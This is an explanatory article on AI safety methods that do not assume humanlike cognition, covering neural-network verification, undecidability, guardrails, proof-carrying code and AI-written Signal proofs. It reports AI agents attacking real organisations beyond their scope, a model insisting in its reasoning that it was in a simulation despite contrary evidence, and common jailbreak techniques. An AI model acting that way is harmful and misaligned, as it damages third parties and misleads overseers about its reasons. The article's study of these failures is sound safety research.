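# AI safety methods meant to work however unlike a human mind an AI is

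## What makes a safety method independent of humanlike cognition?

Much of the reasoning in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, relies on comparing those systems with people. For example, an evaluator might infer that a system that passes a difficult exam probably understands the subject, or that one that behaves well in a hundred situations probably has decent motives and will behave well in the next. These inferences are reasonable for people but may be unreliable for a machine produced by a quite different process, so some researchers look for methods that don't rely on the comparison. A mind-agnostic method is a safety method whose conclusion should hold whether or not the AI's cognition resembles a human's. Such a method has to avoid any assumption of human resemblance, meaning a premise that an AI's concepts, motives, abilities or errors are organised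 roughly as a person's are.

Most of the systems at issue are neural networks, large mathematical functions that turn an input, such as a passage of text, into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. A network's weights are the adjustable numbers that determine this arithmetic. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input, so they change with each input while the weights stay the same. Training sets the weights by using a program that scores the network's output, adjusts the weights slightly to improve the score, and repeats this a huge number of times. Nobody writes the procedure the network ends up following or can simply read it off the weights. A large language model, or LLM, is a neural network that first learns to predict the next piece of text in a large body of writing (pre-training) and then learns to respond in the way its developers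 prefer (post-training).

This section uses the example of a coding assistant, an LLM that reads a company's program files, changes them and runs the results. Its deployment distribution is the range of inputs it receives in real use and how often each occurs, which might mean thousands of routine bug reports and an occasional request that nobody foresaw. Its affordances are the actions it can take in its setting, such as running code or reaching a network. A safety specification states precisely which behaviours or effects are acceptable, for instance that the assistant never writes to a file outside one folder.

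### Four senses of "alien"

People who call AI alien may mean quite different things by it. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, distinguish four of them.

The most familiar difference from human minds is an unusual profile of abilities. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), chief scientist of OpenAI, argues that machine intelligence is not directly comparable to human intelligence. He says a system does not have to match people at everything to become very useful or very dangerous; it only has to surpass them at enough things. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) mentions uneven abilities too, in language models that have advanced mathematical skills but have ranked 9.11 above 9.9. The combination is odd, but both the skill and the mistake are easy to describe.

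An AI might also have unusual goals. Marks and colleagues discuss a picture in which the underlying network is a "shoggoth", a tentacled creature that wears a friendly assistant as a mask and pursues its own goals. The shoggoth's psychology might be inscrutable in practice, but a goal can be very different from anything the AI's developers intended and still be something a person could put into words. Pierucci and colleagues class unusual goals in general as describable.

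*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) describes a program that breaks research papers into small recombinable ideas and searches for coherent combinations that few researchers, given their past work, would be in a position to propose. It scores for both qualities at once because ordinary suggestions from a language model tend to be obvious and random combinations tend to make no sense. The resulting proposals are alien only in their origin, so a scientist can understand and judge them like any others.

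The most radical sense concerns internal distinctions for which no adequate human concept exists. Pierucci and colleagues call these xeno-representations. In their notation, M is the set of distinctions that a model represents and uses, H is the part of M that people can adequately relate to their own concepts, and X = M \ H is the rest. A researcher might know where in the network a member of X occurs, when it is active and how altering it changes the output, and still be unable to say what it represents.

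Pierucci and colleagues give a counting argument that X might not be empty. At any point in its computation, a network is in some internal state, a list of activations z = (z₁, …, zₘ). A distinction divides the possible states into two groups, so it can be represented by the set of states in one of them. Descriptions, whether in words, mathematics or code, are finite strings of symbols, so there are no more of them than there are whole numbers. If there are infinitely many possible states, Cantor's theorem implies that the sets of states outnumber the whole numbers, so some sets have no description. A real network stores its numbers to limited precision, so it has only a finite number N of states and 2ᴺ sets of them. Any of these sets could be described by listing its members, but most of the lists would be far too long to use.

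The count alone doesn't show that trained models have xeno-representations, because the same count would work for the voltages in a radio, and almost all the sets it includes are arbitrary ones that no network uses. Pierucci and colleagues themselves treat the existence of xeno-representations in trained models as an open empirical question, and they expect a large overlap with human concepts because LLMs learn mostly from human writing.

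The four senses undermine different kinds of safety argument. Uneven abilities make it unreliable to infer one skill from another. Strange goals make predictions based on motives unreliable, and unexpected ideas may lead to actions that no tester thought to include. Distinctions without a human counterpart would undermine a search of the network's activations for familiar concepts such as deception, even if the search were carried out perfectly.

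### Why independence is worth having

The motive for these methods comes from a dilemma about an AI that can do nearly every task a competent person can do. Either it gets its abilities in much the way people do, or it does not, though these are two ends of a spectrum with many dimensions. If it gets them as people do, then people can understand it roughly as they understand each other. The danger is that its abilities could grow very fast, because a humanlike mind in software would be easy to copy and enlarge.

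If an AI does not think like a human, familiarity with human minds won't help anyone work out what it is trying to do. People mostly understand each other by using their own minds as a model. When a programmer sees a colleague delete a failing test late on a Friday, she can guess why, because she has faced deadlines herself and knows what else a person in that position would be weighing. Her guess works only because she and her colleague have much the same goal and weigh it against much the same concerns. If an AI doesn't share those concerns, she has only a record of its past behaviour and whatever patterns she can find in it. Those patterns may hold well while the AI keeps doing the same kind of work, but they are likely to fail when the kind of work changes.

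This side of the dilemma has an exception, however, because some constraints on behaviour do not depend on what produces the behaviour. A valid proof is valid whoever or whatever wrote it, and a locked door keeps out burglars with all sorts of motives. Mind-agnostic methods are attempts to extend such constraints far enough to support a safety argument. Whether strange motives might be safe in themselves is a separate dispute. Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that they could be, though he grants that strangeness makes their effects harder to predict.

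Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disagree that human resemblance is a poor guide and recommend reasoning about AI assistants in human terms. On their account, an LLM learns in pre-training to simulate many characters, or personas, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. As evidence, they cite cases where narrow training has broad effects. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code in reply to simple requests, it also began to express a wish to harm people. The two behaviors seem unrelated, but someone who slips security holes into a client's program is more likely than most to be malicious. When the training prompts asked for insecure code outright, the broad effect disappeared, as one would expect if complying with a request did not suggest bad character.

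This predictive success counts against the view that human comparisons are worthless, but it does not show that they are complete. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the persona explains, and they report a result that fits neither view neatly. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message about a coin toss in which heads would lead to a probability problem and tails to a request for help poisoning a city's water supply. The model continued the message with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Across many variants, the version of the model from before post-training usually gave the two outcomes about even odds. So a preference belonging to the Assistant had affected text written in the user's voice. Marks and colleagues do not think such observations settle much. They add that persona-based predictions did not seem to get worse during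 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but that larger post-training could produce goals that belong to no persona.

The assumption that an AI resembles a human mind is best treated as an empirical bet. It is often a good bet, but nobody can yet reliably estimate how likely it is to be right. A safety method that doesn't need this assumption is worth having even for someone who expects it to hold.

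### Four families of method

Formal verification treats a system, or something the system has produced, as a mathematical object and tries to prove that it meets a safety specification. Whether the proof succeeds depends only on the mathematics, so the method doesn't assume that the system thinks like a human.

Broad behavioural testing runs a system on many inputs and counts the failures. It estimates how often the system fails on a certain kind of input but does not explain why.

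Restriction removes dangerous knowledge from a system or takes away some of its means of affecting the world. This is meant to leave the system unable to cause certain harms, whatever it is disposed to do.

In analysis without named concepts, researchers look for stable patterns in a network's activations and test them by intervention, deliberately changing the network's internal state to see what happens. They can do this before they know what a pattern means, and Pierucci and colleagues think researchers may have to if xeno-representations exist.

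### Where human resemblance enters a safety argument

A method from any of these families can still assume that an AI resembles a human mind. For example, a proof can depend on a human guess about which inputs matter, and a test on a human guess about what failure looks like. The assumption can enter in three places: the account of how the system works inside, the choice of what to look for, and the inference from observed behaviour to unobserved behaviour.

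Accounts of a system's inner workings often start from the reasons the system gives. For example, an engineer might read a coding assistant's note that it removed a safety check because the check was redundant, and assume that this was the real reason. Pierucci and colleagues discuss a set of incidents that shows how unsafe this inference can be. Anthropic had told several Claude models that they were working in simulated cybersecurity environments with no internet access, but a configuration error let them reach real systems belonging to other organisations. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly wrote in its chain of thought (the reasoning text that a model produces before it answers) that it was in a simulation, even as strong evidence to the contrary accumulated. By human standards this looks like an honest mistake, but the attacks did not reliably stop when Anthropic made it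 clearer that the environment was real. The company then warned against inferring what Claude "believed" from its chain of thought alone. Analysis of the network's internals gave weak evidence that the model's statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it. The stated reason was a poor guide to the cause, but Pierucci and colleagues do not claim that an alien concept was at work, and nothing in the case requires one.

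Assumptions about humanlike cognition can also enter a safety method less visibly, through the choice of what to look for. Testers might search a coding assistant's work for hidden back doors, since that is how a malicious programmer does damage, and never check for a harmful habit that no programmer has. Safety evaluations generally look for deception, power seeking, flattery and other categories that people understood in advance. Research on the insides of networks has a similar bias. A probe, a small program that learns to read a property from a network's activations, needs examples that a person has already labelled with that property. Pierucci and colleagues conclude that the many familiar concepts researchers have found inside LLMs are not a complete list of what is there, because the instruments were built to find familiar things. Marks and colleagues find the human comparison more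 useful, but they concede that the parts of a network researchers can interpret may disproportionately be the parts that support their own account.

Every safety argument also has to reason from what has been observed to what has not, and that step often relies heavily on the AI's resemblance to humans. A company might give a coding assistant access to a live customer database because it passed a hard engineering exam, assuming that anyone able to pass would know better than to wipe the data. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains why this assumption is sound for people. People misunderstand a concept in only a few, structured ways, and examiners write questions that catch those misunderstandings. A test made for humans is therefore valid for an LLM only if the LLM's misunderstandings have the same structure. In the paper's experiments, models could define concepts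 almost perfectly but struggled to apply them, which suggests that their misunderstandings do not always have that structure.

Values may carry over just as unevenly. Pachocki cites the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents followed a rule against manipulating people into giving them access, but took other actions that were out of scope and against the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere. A person who refused on principle to trick an employee would probably have refused to break in too. The comparison with humans would have misled here, though it helped in the insecure-code experiments, and no one has a theory for predicting when it will help. A mind-agnostic method must replace that comparison with something such as a proof that covers every input or a sample drawn from the deployment distribution.

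### Human concepts in the goal

A mind-agnostic method can still use human concepts to define what an AI should do, even though the AI may be nothing like a human. Harm to people, for example, can only be defined in human terms. A toxicologist likewise defines poisoning by its effects on patients, without supposing that arsenic resembles them. Pachocki separates the standard from the system that has to meet it. He says we cannot assume that an AI will follow human principles or generalise from them as a human would, and in the next sentence he describes alignment as getting it to do the right thing "by human standards".

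A coding assistant might have a rule that it must never send customers' medical records outside the company. "Customer" and "medical record" are human concepts, but a filter on outgoing data could enforce the rule, and the case for the filter would not rely on any claim about how the assistant thinks. Someone who argues that the filter is unnecessary because the assistant understands privacy is again assuming that it resembles a human. One way to check an argument for this assumption is to remove every premise that likens the system to a person and see whether the conclusion still follows.

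The check is harder to apply to words like "deceive", which describe both an effect on a person and a state of the system. Suppose a specification forbids the assistant to leave a user with a false belief about what a program does. Testers can establish a breach by finding out what the user came to believe. But if the specification forbids the assistant to intend to mislead the user, testers must decide what would count as an intention inside a neural network, and their only model for that is the human case.

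## Can a neural network be proved safe?

Formal verification needs a specification stated in terms of the numbers a network takes in and puts out, without words like "intend". A program can sometimes prove that a network meets such a specification for every input in a region. Testing can't do this, because even after running a million inputs, a tester has to infer how the network behaves on the rest.

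### Covering every input at once

The basic technique is bound propagation. A program starts with the range of possible values for each input and works forward through the network, calculating a range certain to contain each later value. Many of the networks that researchers have verified consist largely of ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero (ReLU(z) = max(0, z)).

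Suppose a tiny network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. Its two hidden units are h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), and its output is y = h₁ + h₂. The specification is that y never exceeds 1.5.

Interval arithmetic, the simplest form of bound propagation, bounds each number separately. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₁ lies between 0 and 1. Likewise, h₂ lies between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct, since no input makes y larger than 2, but it is too loose to prove the claim. The true maximum is 1, because y is the distance between x₁ and x₂. The bound is too high because interval arithmetic ignores the fact that h₁ and h₂ depend on the same inputs and can't both be large.

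The remedy is to split the problem into cases. If x₁ is at least x₂, then x₂ − x₁ is zero or negative, so h₂ is 0 and y equals h₁, which is at most 1. If x₁ is less than x₂, then h₁ is 0 and y is again at most 1. Every input falls into one of these cases, which proves that y never exceeds 1. If the specification had required y to stay below 0.9, no proof would exist, and a search could have found a counterexample such as x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.

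Splitting can produce a very large number of cases. Each ReLU unit is either active (passing its number on) or inactive (giving zero), so a network with n units may need 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Usually most of these are unnecessary, as in the example, where a single split settled both units. But *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is an NP-complete problem, and every known method for such problems can take exponentially long in the worst case.

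Better bounds reduce the number of splits. A program can bound each unit by a straight line that depends on the inputs instead of by a fixed number. When z lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2. With z = x₁ − x₂, this gives h₁ ≤ (z + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (−z + 1)/2. Adding these bounds cancels z and gives y ≤ 1 without a split. On larger networks, the lines leave some slack that only splitting can remove.

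### The aircraft collision networks

Katz and colleagues tried their method on early prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. The system had relied on a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so engineers trained 45 small networks to replace it in less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU units and takes five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and both aircraft's speeds. It scores five options: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Earlier certification had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these could not rule out bad advice somewhere between the simulated points.

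Reluplex, a program by Katz and colleagues, looks for an input that violates the property. It extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities. During the search, it lets some ReLU units have outputs that don't match their inputs, repairs them one at a time, and splits on a unit only after repairing it five times. Splitting on about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest. If the search ends with no violating input, the property holds throughout the region.

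Two of the properties required that the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was directly ahead. Reluplex proved both for all 42 networks it checked, taking about eight hours for one property and three and a half for the other. It took about 110 hours to prove a property about distant, slower aircraft for 41 networks, and ran out of time on another four. It also found a fault in one network. When the vertical separation was large and the previous advice was "weak left", the network should have advised "weak left" again or "clear of conflict", but for some input it advised neither. Simulations had already shown signs of the discrepancy, and the engineers planned to retrain the network.

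Another property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. It failed in 35 networks, but the researchers later judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks had a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice. The fault was in the specification, and the engineers had to find this out by thinking about flying. A verifier, a program that checks a proof that a system or output meets a specification, cannot check whether the specification is a good one.

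### What the tools can handle now

The field's annual contest, VNN-COMP, gives competing tools a set of networks, each with an input region, a condition on the output and a time limit, and the tools have to find a proof or a counterexample themselves. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that the best tools have converged on combining straight-line bounds with splitting and running both on graphics processors. The table gives results for the winner, α,β-CROWN, on some of the tasks.

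| Task | Parameters per network | Property | Time limit for each instance | Proved | Disproved | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Advice is right throughout a region | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| safeNLP | 4,000 | A sentence keeps its class when reworded | 20 seconds | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | An image keeps its label when pixels change slightly | 100 seconds | 100 | 29 | 71 |

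Some of the ACAS Xu problems originally took days or never finished, but three tools now solve all 186 within the time limit. The CIFAR-100 figures understate what the tools can do with ordinary images, because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the task, removed the images that a basic bounding method could already handle. Still, the CIFAR-100 networks have a few million parameters, and more than a third of the problems remained unsolved. The largest network in the competition, an image classifier, had 138 million parameters, while current language models have many billions.

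The safeNLP benchmark was the closest the competition came to a guarantee about language. Its two datasets cover people asking a chatbot whether it is human and requests for medical advice. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the benchmark's designers reduced to 30. They generated many rewordings of each sentence and drew the smallest box that contained them all in this 30-dimensional space. The verification tool then had to prove that a small classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the box. The classifier did not do so for 647 of the 1,080 boxes, even though the designers had trained it to resist this kind of change.

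These results have limited bearing on language. A new rewording might fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply, and a counterexample inside the box might not correspond to any sentence. The proof also covers only the small classifier, not the language model that produced the numbers. The designers suggest that verified classifiers like this could still be useful as filters in front of larger systems. None of the competition's tasks involved a network that generates text, though a few included vision transformers, which are image-processing versions of the type of network behind most language models. For one of these tasks, in image classification, its designers kept the networks to two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters because transformers are hard to verify.

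The tools also make mistakes. One tool, NNV, reported proofs for 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 instances, far more than the winner. But α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples for 29 of the same 200, so the two disagree on at least 19. Kaulen and colleagues count 19 incorrect results against NNV across the main set of tasks, after allowing for tiny rounding errors. To handle larger networks, NNV's developers added a method that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

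A proof about exact arithmetic may not hold for the network on the chip that runs it, because chips round numbers. The organisers found inputs that violated a property on one kind of hardware and satisfied it on another because the machines rounded differently. Katz and colleagues had already acknowledged that they could not fully guarantee their own program's results because of rounding.

These failures were in the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for a proof to establish what people think it does. It includes the specification, the mathematical model of the machine or the world, and the program that checks the proof. ACAS Xu had a bad specification, the rounding cases had an inaccurate model of the machine, and NNV's wrong answers came from the checking. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require tools to write out their proofs so that a separate, simpler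 program can check them.

### What the proofs say about a network

None of these proofs depends on assumptions about how a network thinks. They treat the weights as a list of numbers, and the same reasoning would apply to weights picked at random. This makes verification the clearest example of a method that works however unlike a human mind an AI is. Human judgement enters only through the specification. For example, researchers pick small pixel changes because a person would still see the same picture.

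The properties that can be proved are numerical and mostly very local. Katz and colleagues define a network as δ-locally robust at an input x if it gives the same label to every input whose numbers each differ from those of x by at most δ. A proof for one photograph does not apply to another. They also tried to prove a global version that covers all inputs together, but managed it only for small networks. In one VNN-COMP task, about recognising objects in a room, the regions of inputs to be checked are as small as a camera movement of a hundredth of a millimetre. A few tasks cover every state a system can be in, but only for simple controllers with two to six state variables.

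A proof about a network also doesn't establish what happens when someone uses it. The ACAS Xu proofs establish what advice the networks give, but Katz and colleagues left for later whether following that advice prevents collisions. Sasaki (2026), reporting on the companion competition ARCH-COMP, likewise distinguishes VNN-COMP's questions about a network alone from questions about a whole system containing the network, such as a vehicle whose movements change the network's next input.

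The gap is wider for the coding assistant. Its developers might, in principle, prove that its next word stays the same when certain numbers change slightly. Proving that it never writes outside one folder would require reasoning about long sequences of words, the commands they form and what the operating system does with those commands. For a rule like this, checking each command may be easier than proving anything about the network that wrote it. Understanding how a network does its calculation can also shorten a proof, though so far this approach is also limited in scale.

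### Does undecidability rule out proof?

Some researchers argue that, apart from the problem of scale, mathematics rules out a general proof of safety. They rely mainly on Rice's theorem, which covers properties of what a program computes, as opposed to how its code looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

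The proof relies on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm answers this correctly in every case. *The Unverifiability of AGI Alignment* (title shortened) derives Rice's theorem from Turing's result in the standard way.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses a construction that is easy to adapt to safety. Given any program and input, one can build a larger program that simulates the smaller one on that input and does something harmful if the simulation finishes. The larger program is harmful exactly when the smaller one halts, so a perfect detector of harmful programs would solve the halting problem.

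Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, describe a more direct argument that no verifier can correctly classify every AI as safe or unsafe. If one existed, someone could write an AI that runs the verifier on its own code and does the opposite of what the verifier predicts. The AI would produce a forbidden output if the answer were "safe" and only permitted outputs if it were "unsafe", so the verifier would be wrong either way. Alfonseca and colleagues, whose work the paper discusses, used similar reasoning to argue that no algorithm can decide in general whether an AI would harm people or whether anyone could contain it.

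These results rule out a single procedure that gives the right answer for every possible program. They don't rule out a procedure that sometimes gives no answer but is always right when it does, and they don't prevent anyone from proving that a particular program is safe. Developers also don't have to judge every possible program, because they can build one they can verify and refuse to deploy any they can't.

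Melo and colleagues make essentially this reply. They accept the theorem but stress that it concerns arbitrary AIs, and they recommend building systems from components and operations that already have proofs. An ordinary network with a fixed number of layers always finishes its calculation. If its input has L bits, there are 2ᴸ possible inputs, and a program could in principle check them all, so the question is decidable. In practice the check is hopeless. Even an ACAS Xu network, if each of its five inputs is a 32-bit number, has 2¹⁶⁰ possible inputs, or about 10⁴⁸. The obstacle for networks like these is the amount of computation a proof takes, which the undecidability theorems don't address.

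Melo and colleagues also propose a less demanding design, in which a second program, the judge, checks each output before release. If the judge rejects an output, the system returns a harmless default. Every output of the combined system therefore satisfies the judge, whatever the network does. This guarantee is only as good as the judge, and Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main difficulty.

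Running a model in a loop brings back the problem of undecidability. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, an earlier version of the paper, point out that an agent calls a language model repeatedly, with no guarantee that it will ever stop. A judge that approves each output separately may also miss the effect of the whole sequence. The coding assistant could copy a file in one step and delete the original in another, with each step acceptable by itself. Limiting the number of steps forces the system to halt, so its properties become decidable again. As Melo and colleagues say, this doesn't make the system aligned, and it doesn't make the check practical either. The system can also do serious damage before it reaches the limit.

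### Gödel and the guardrails

A more recent impossibility argument concerns guardrails, the filters and rules that companies put around a language model to block unacceptable requests. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) describes it as a proof that, for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt will defeat it. Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, published the proof in *IEEE Security & Privacy*. If it establishes the headline's claim, no filter could support a complete safety argument.

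*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) starts from Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Let x be a prompt that the policy blocks, and consider the statement "every algorithm that outputs x is longer than n bits". Only finitely many algorithms have n bits or fewer, and the policy blocks infinitely many prompts, so the statement is true of infinitely many blocked prompts.

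A program could search through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs until it finds a proof of the statement for some x, and then output that x. It would need to contain only some fixed instructions and the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write, so for large n it would be much shorter than n bits. If it found a proof, it would be a short algorithm that outputs x, which contradicts the proof that no short algorithm does. So it never finds one, and the statement can't be proved for any blocked prompt, even though it is true for some.

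The argument so far is standard, but the unprovable truth is about the length of algorithms, not whether a prompt is harmful, and the policy already blocks the prompt in question. Vassilev nevertheless concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, which doesn't follow. A guardrail that accepts only a hundred approved prompts is finite, and no harmful prompt gets past it. The theorem still applies to this guardrail, because there are unprovable truths about the prompts it rejects, but those truths don't affect what it lets through.

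Vassilev gives a second version for real systems, which accept prompts only up to a certain length. The number of blocked prompts is then finite, so short algorithms might be able to output all of them. If they can, the statement about algorithm length is false, and in the proof Vassilev counts the checker's failure to prove it as satisfying the theorem. But the theorem requires a true statement that the checker can't prove, and failing to prove a false one is not a defect in the checker.

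The mathematics leaves open whether a guardrail can be both secure and useful. An assistant that accepts only a hundred prompts would be of little use, and one that accepts ordinary language has to cope with all the ways of disguising a request. Vassilev lists many that attackers have used, such as spelling out a forbidden word in a drawing made of keyboard characters, wrapping a request in fiction, or escalating gradually over a long conversation. These attacks are good evidence that the guardrails people build will keep failing, but they don't show that every possible guardrail must fail.

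He advises searching constantly for new attacks, updating the guardrails against each one, and limiting the damage when an attack succeeds. According to Help Net Security, he hopes to reach a point where finding a new attack costs more than attackers can afford. This advice rests on the history of successful attacks and does not depend on the theorem.

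## Can an AI's outputs be proved safe without examining the AI?

A developer who can't prove anything useful about a network can still try to prove something about its outputs, without examining the network itself. Each output, such as a program or a command to a machine, must come with a proof that it meets the safety specification, and a separate program accepts the output only if the proof is valid. Computer scientists have studied this method since the 1990s as proof-carrying code. They wanted to let a computer safely run programs from an untrusted source, which is much like the problem of using an AI with unknown motives.

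### Why the author's motives drop out

Suppose the coding assistant must write a routine that stores each customer's record in a table with n slots, numbered from 0 to n − 1. Other data lies just past the end of the table, so the specification requires the routine always to pick a slot i with 0 ≤ i < n. The assistant proposes i = k mod n, the remainder when the customer's number k is divided by n.

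It also supplies a proof. For any whole numbers k ≥ 0 and n ≥ 1, there are whole numbers q and r such that k = qn + r and 0 ≤ r < n. The routine returns r, so i = r and therefore 0 ≤ i < n. A real proof would use much smaller steps, written in a language that a machine can read.

The checker goes through the proof line by line. Each line must be an axiom or an established theorem, or follow from earlier lines by one of a short list of rules. The last line must be the exact statement the developers asked for, about the exact program the assistant submitted. The company runs the program if every line passes and discards it otherwise.

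Now suppose the assistant, by mistake or on purpose, submits i = k mod (n + 1) instead. When k = n, this gives slot n, which is one past the end of the table. The claim that the routine stays inside the table is now false, so anything the assistant offers as a proof must contain an invalid step. The checker would reject the routine even if the assistant were malicious, were far cleverer than its overseers or used concepts that no human has.

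A checker is sound if, for every output o and every text p, it accepts p as a proof about o only when o meets the specification. This must hold even for texts written by the most capable adversary. Checking a proof is mechanical even when finding it takes great ingenuity, so the checker can be a short program that people can inspect thoroughly.

Developers learn much less from a rejection than from an acceptance. The rejected program may be safe and have a proof that the assistant failed to find. The undecidability results don't rule out the method because it doesn't have to accept every safe program.

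A hostile author could still get harmful code through. A bug in the checker could let a false theorem pass, and an AI that tries millions of proofs might find the bug without looking for it. The post *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* argues that people who recommend formal methods for AI wrongly assume that formal code can't be sloppy. The author can also choose any program that meets the specification, so its motives still matter for anything the specification doesn't cover. For example, the rule about slots would allow a routine that stores every record correctly and also sends a copy to a stranger.

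### The Guaranteed Safe AI framework

The routine in the example acts only on a computer's memory, which has a precise description. An AI that runs a chemical plant acts on the physical world, so a proof about its actions also needs a description of that world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a framework with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions change its environment. A safety specification defines safety in the model's terms. A verifier provides an auditable proof that the AI satisfies the specification relative to the model.

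In the version that doesn't examine the AI, a gatekeeper controls which actions the AI can take, much like the judge that Melo and colleagues proposed. It allows an action only if the verifier finds a proof that the action's modelled effects meet the specification. Otherwise, it substitutes a safe default.

Suppose an AI controls the heater on a tank of liquid at 80 °C, and the specification is that the temperature never exceeds 100 °C. The heater adds 2 °C a minute, but the engineers aren't sure of the rate, so their world model allows anything from 1 to 3. The AI proposes six minutes of heating. In the model's worst case the tank reaches 80 + 3 × 6 = 98 °C, so the plan can be proved to meet the specification and the heater goes on. If the AI proposes eight minutes, the worst case is 104 °C and the gatekeeper keeps the heater off, although the tank would have reached only 96 °C.

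A model that deliberately allows more than can really happen is called a conservative over-approximation. With such a model, the proof holds without exact knowledge of the heater, as long as the true rate lies within the range, but the gatekeeper also blocks some safe actions.

Dalrymple and colleagues don't always require an absolute proof; they also accept a reliable upper limit on the probability of breaking the specification. If no proof can be found or the unwanted behaviour is hard to define formally, they accept an estimate of that limit that converges with more computation. They are stricter about the world model, which should cover all potential future effects of the AI and its environment that are relevant to the specification. For the tank, that takes a few equations. For an AI that gives medical advice to millions of people, it could take much of biology and economics.

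### AlphaProof Code and the Signal protocol

*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest demonstration so far of proofs written by AI and checked by machine. A group at Google DeepMind used AI agents to prove security properties of libsignal, the reference implementation of the Signal protocol. The protocol is a set of rules for exchanging encrypted messages, and it protects conversations in the Signal app, WhatsApp and Google Messages.

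The proofs were about the compiled program, the instructions that an Arm processor executes, so a compiler error couldn't make the code that runs differ from the code that was verified. One agent, guided by people, wrote specifications in Lean, a language for machine-checkable mathematics. Other agents searched for proofs on their own. The system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel, the small program at the core of the language, checked it against the approved specification.

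The proofs cover two parts of the protocol. In the PQXDH handshake, two people establish a shared secret by a method designed to resist future quantum computers. The Triple Ratchet then keeps changing the keys during their conversation. Chaudhuri and colleagues proved that the handshake's secret stays secret and that the parties are who they claim to be. They also proved forward secrecy, so someone who steals today's keys can't read yesterday's messages, and post-compromise security, so a conversation becomes private again after a temporary break-in.

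The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof. The proof rests on the specifications and the description of the processor, about 26,000 lines in all, which people have to trust. The method is attractive in practice because a team can review those 26,000 lines, and nobody needs to read the proof or know what the agents were trying to do when they wrote it.

The result is narrower than some headlines suggested. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the proofs cover a small test program that uses libsignal for one-to-one sessions and messaging, but not the rest of the library. Libnanews' *Signal* adds that the proof assumes the low-level cryptographic components meet their contracts, which state what each component does. If one of them didn't, the theorem would still be valid, but the messages might not be private.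 The proofs also don't cover the app around the library, and a malicious version could copy each message before encrypting it.

The group also tested whether a broken program could satisfy its specification, by putting two previously fixed defects back into an isolated copy of the code. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that in both cases the system produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure. These proofs are stronger evidence than a failure to verify the altered code, which might only mean that the agents weren't good enough. They show that the specification was strict enough to exclude two real mistakes. But both were already known, so the test gives little idea of how many unknown mistakes the specification would miss.

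The project took four weeks, while comparable proofs have taken experts years. Google has not disclosed what it cost. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* notes that earlier verification work by the Signal Foundation sped up the analysis. A system that nobody had tried to describe formally would probably have taken longer.

### What people still have to get right

Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* quotes the DeepMind researchers as writing that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". The researchers report that most of their effort went into specifications.

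*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), which describes using AI agents to verify xv6, a small operating system written for teaching, similarly reports that changing existing specifications took longer than any other part of the work. The researchers wanted to prove, among other things, that typing "echo hello world" produces the right output, but their specifications of what the operating system guarantees to programs were too weak for this in many places. Each failed proof revealed one gap, and the researchers had to modify many files to fix it before the next attempt could reveal another.

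A gap of this kind is safe because it stops the proof. A mistake that makes the theorem easier to prove is more dangerous, since the proof then goes through. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes a mistake of this second kind, which the cryptography company Succinct found in its own trusted base. The mistake had weakened a theorem, and Succinct was lucky that Claude proved the stronger version anyway, since the weaker one would have been easier. Succinct recommends writing the trusted base by hand and using the language model only for proofs. That advice matters more than Claude's choice of theorem to a safety argument meant to hold for any kind of mind, because such an argument can't assume that an AI will prove more than the checker requires.

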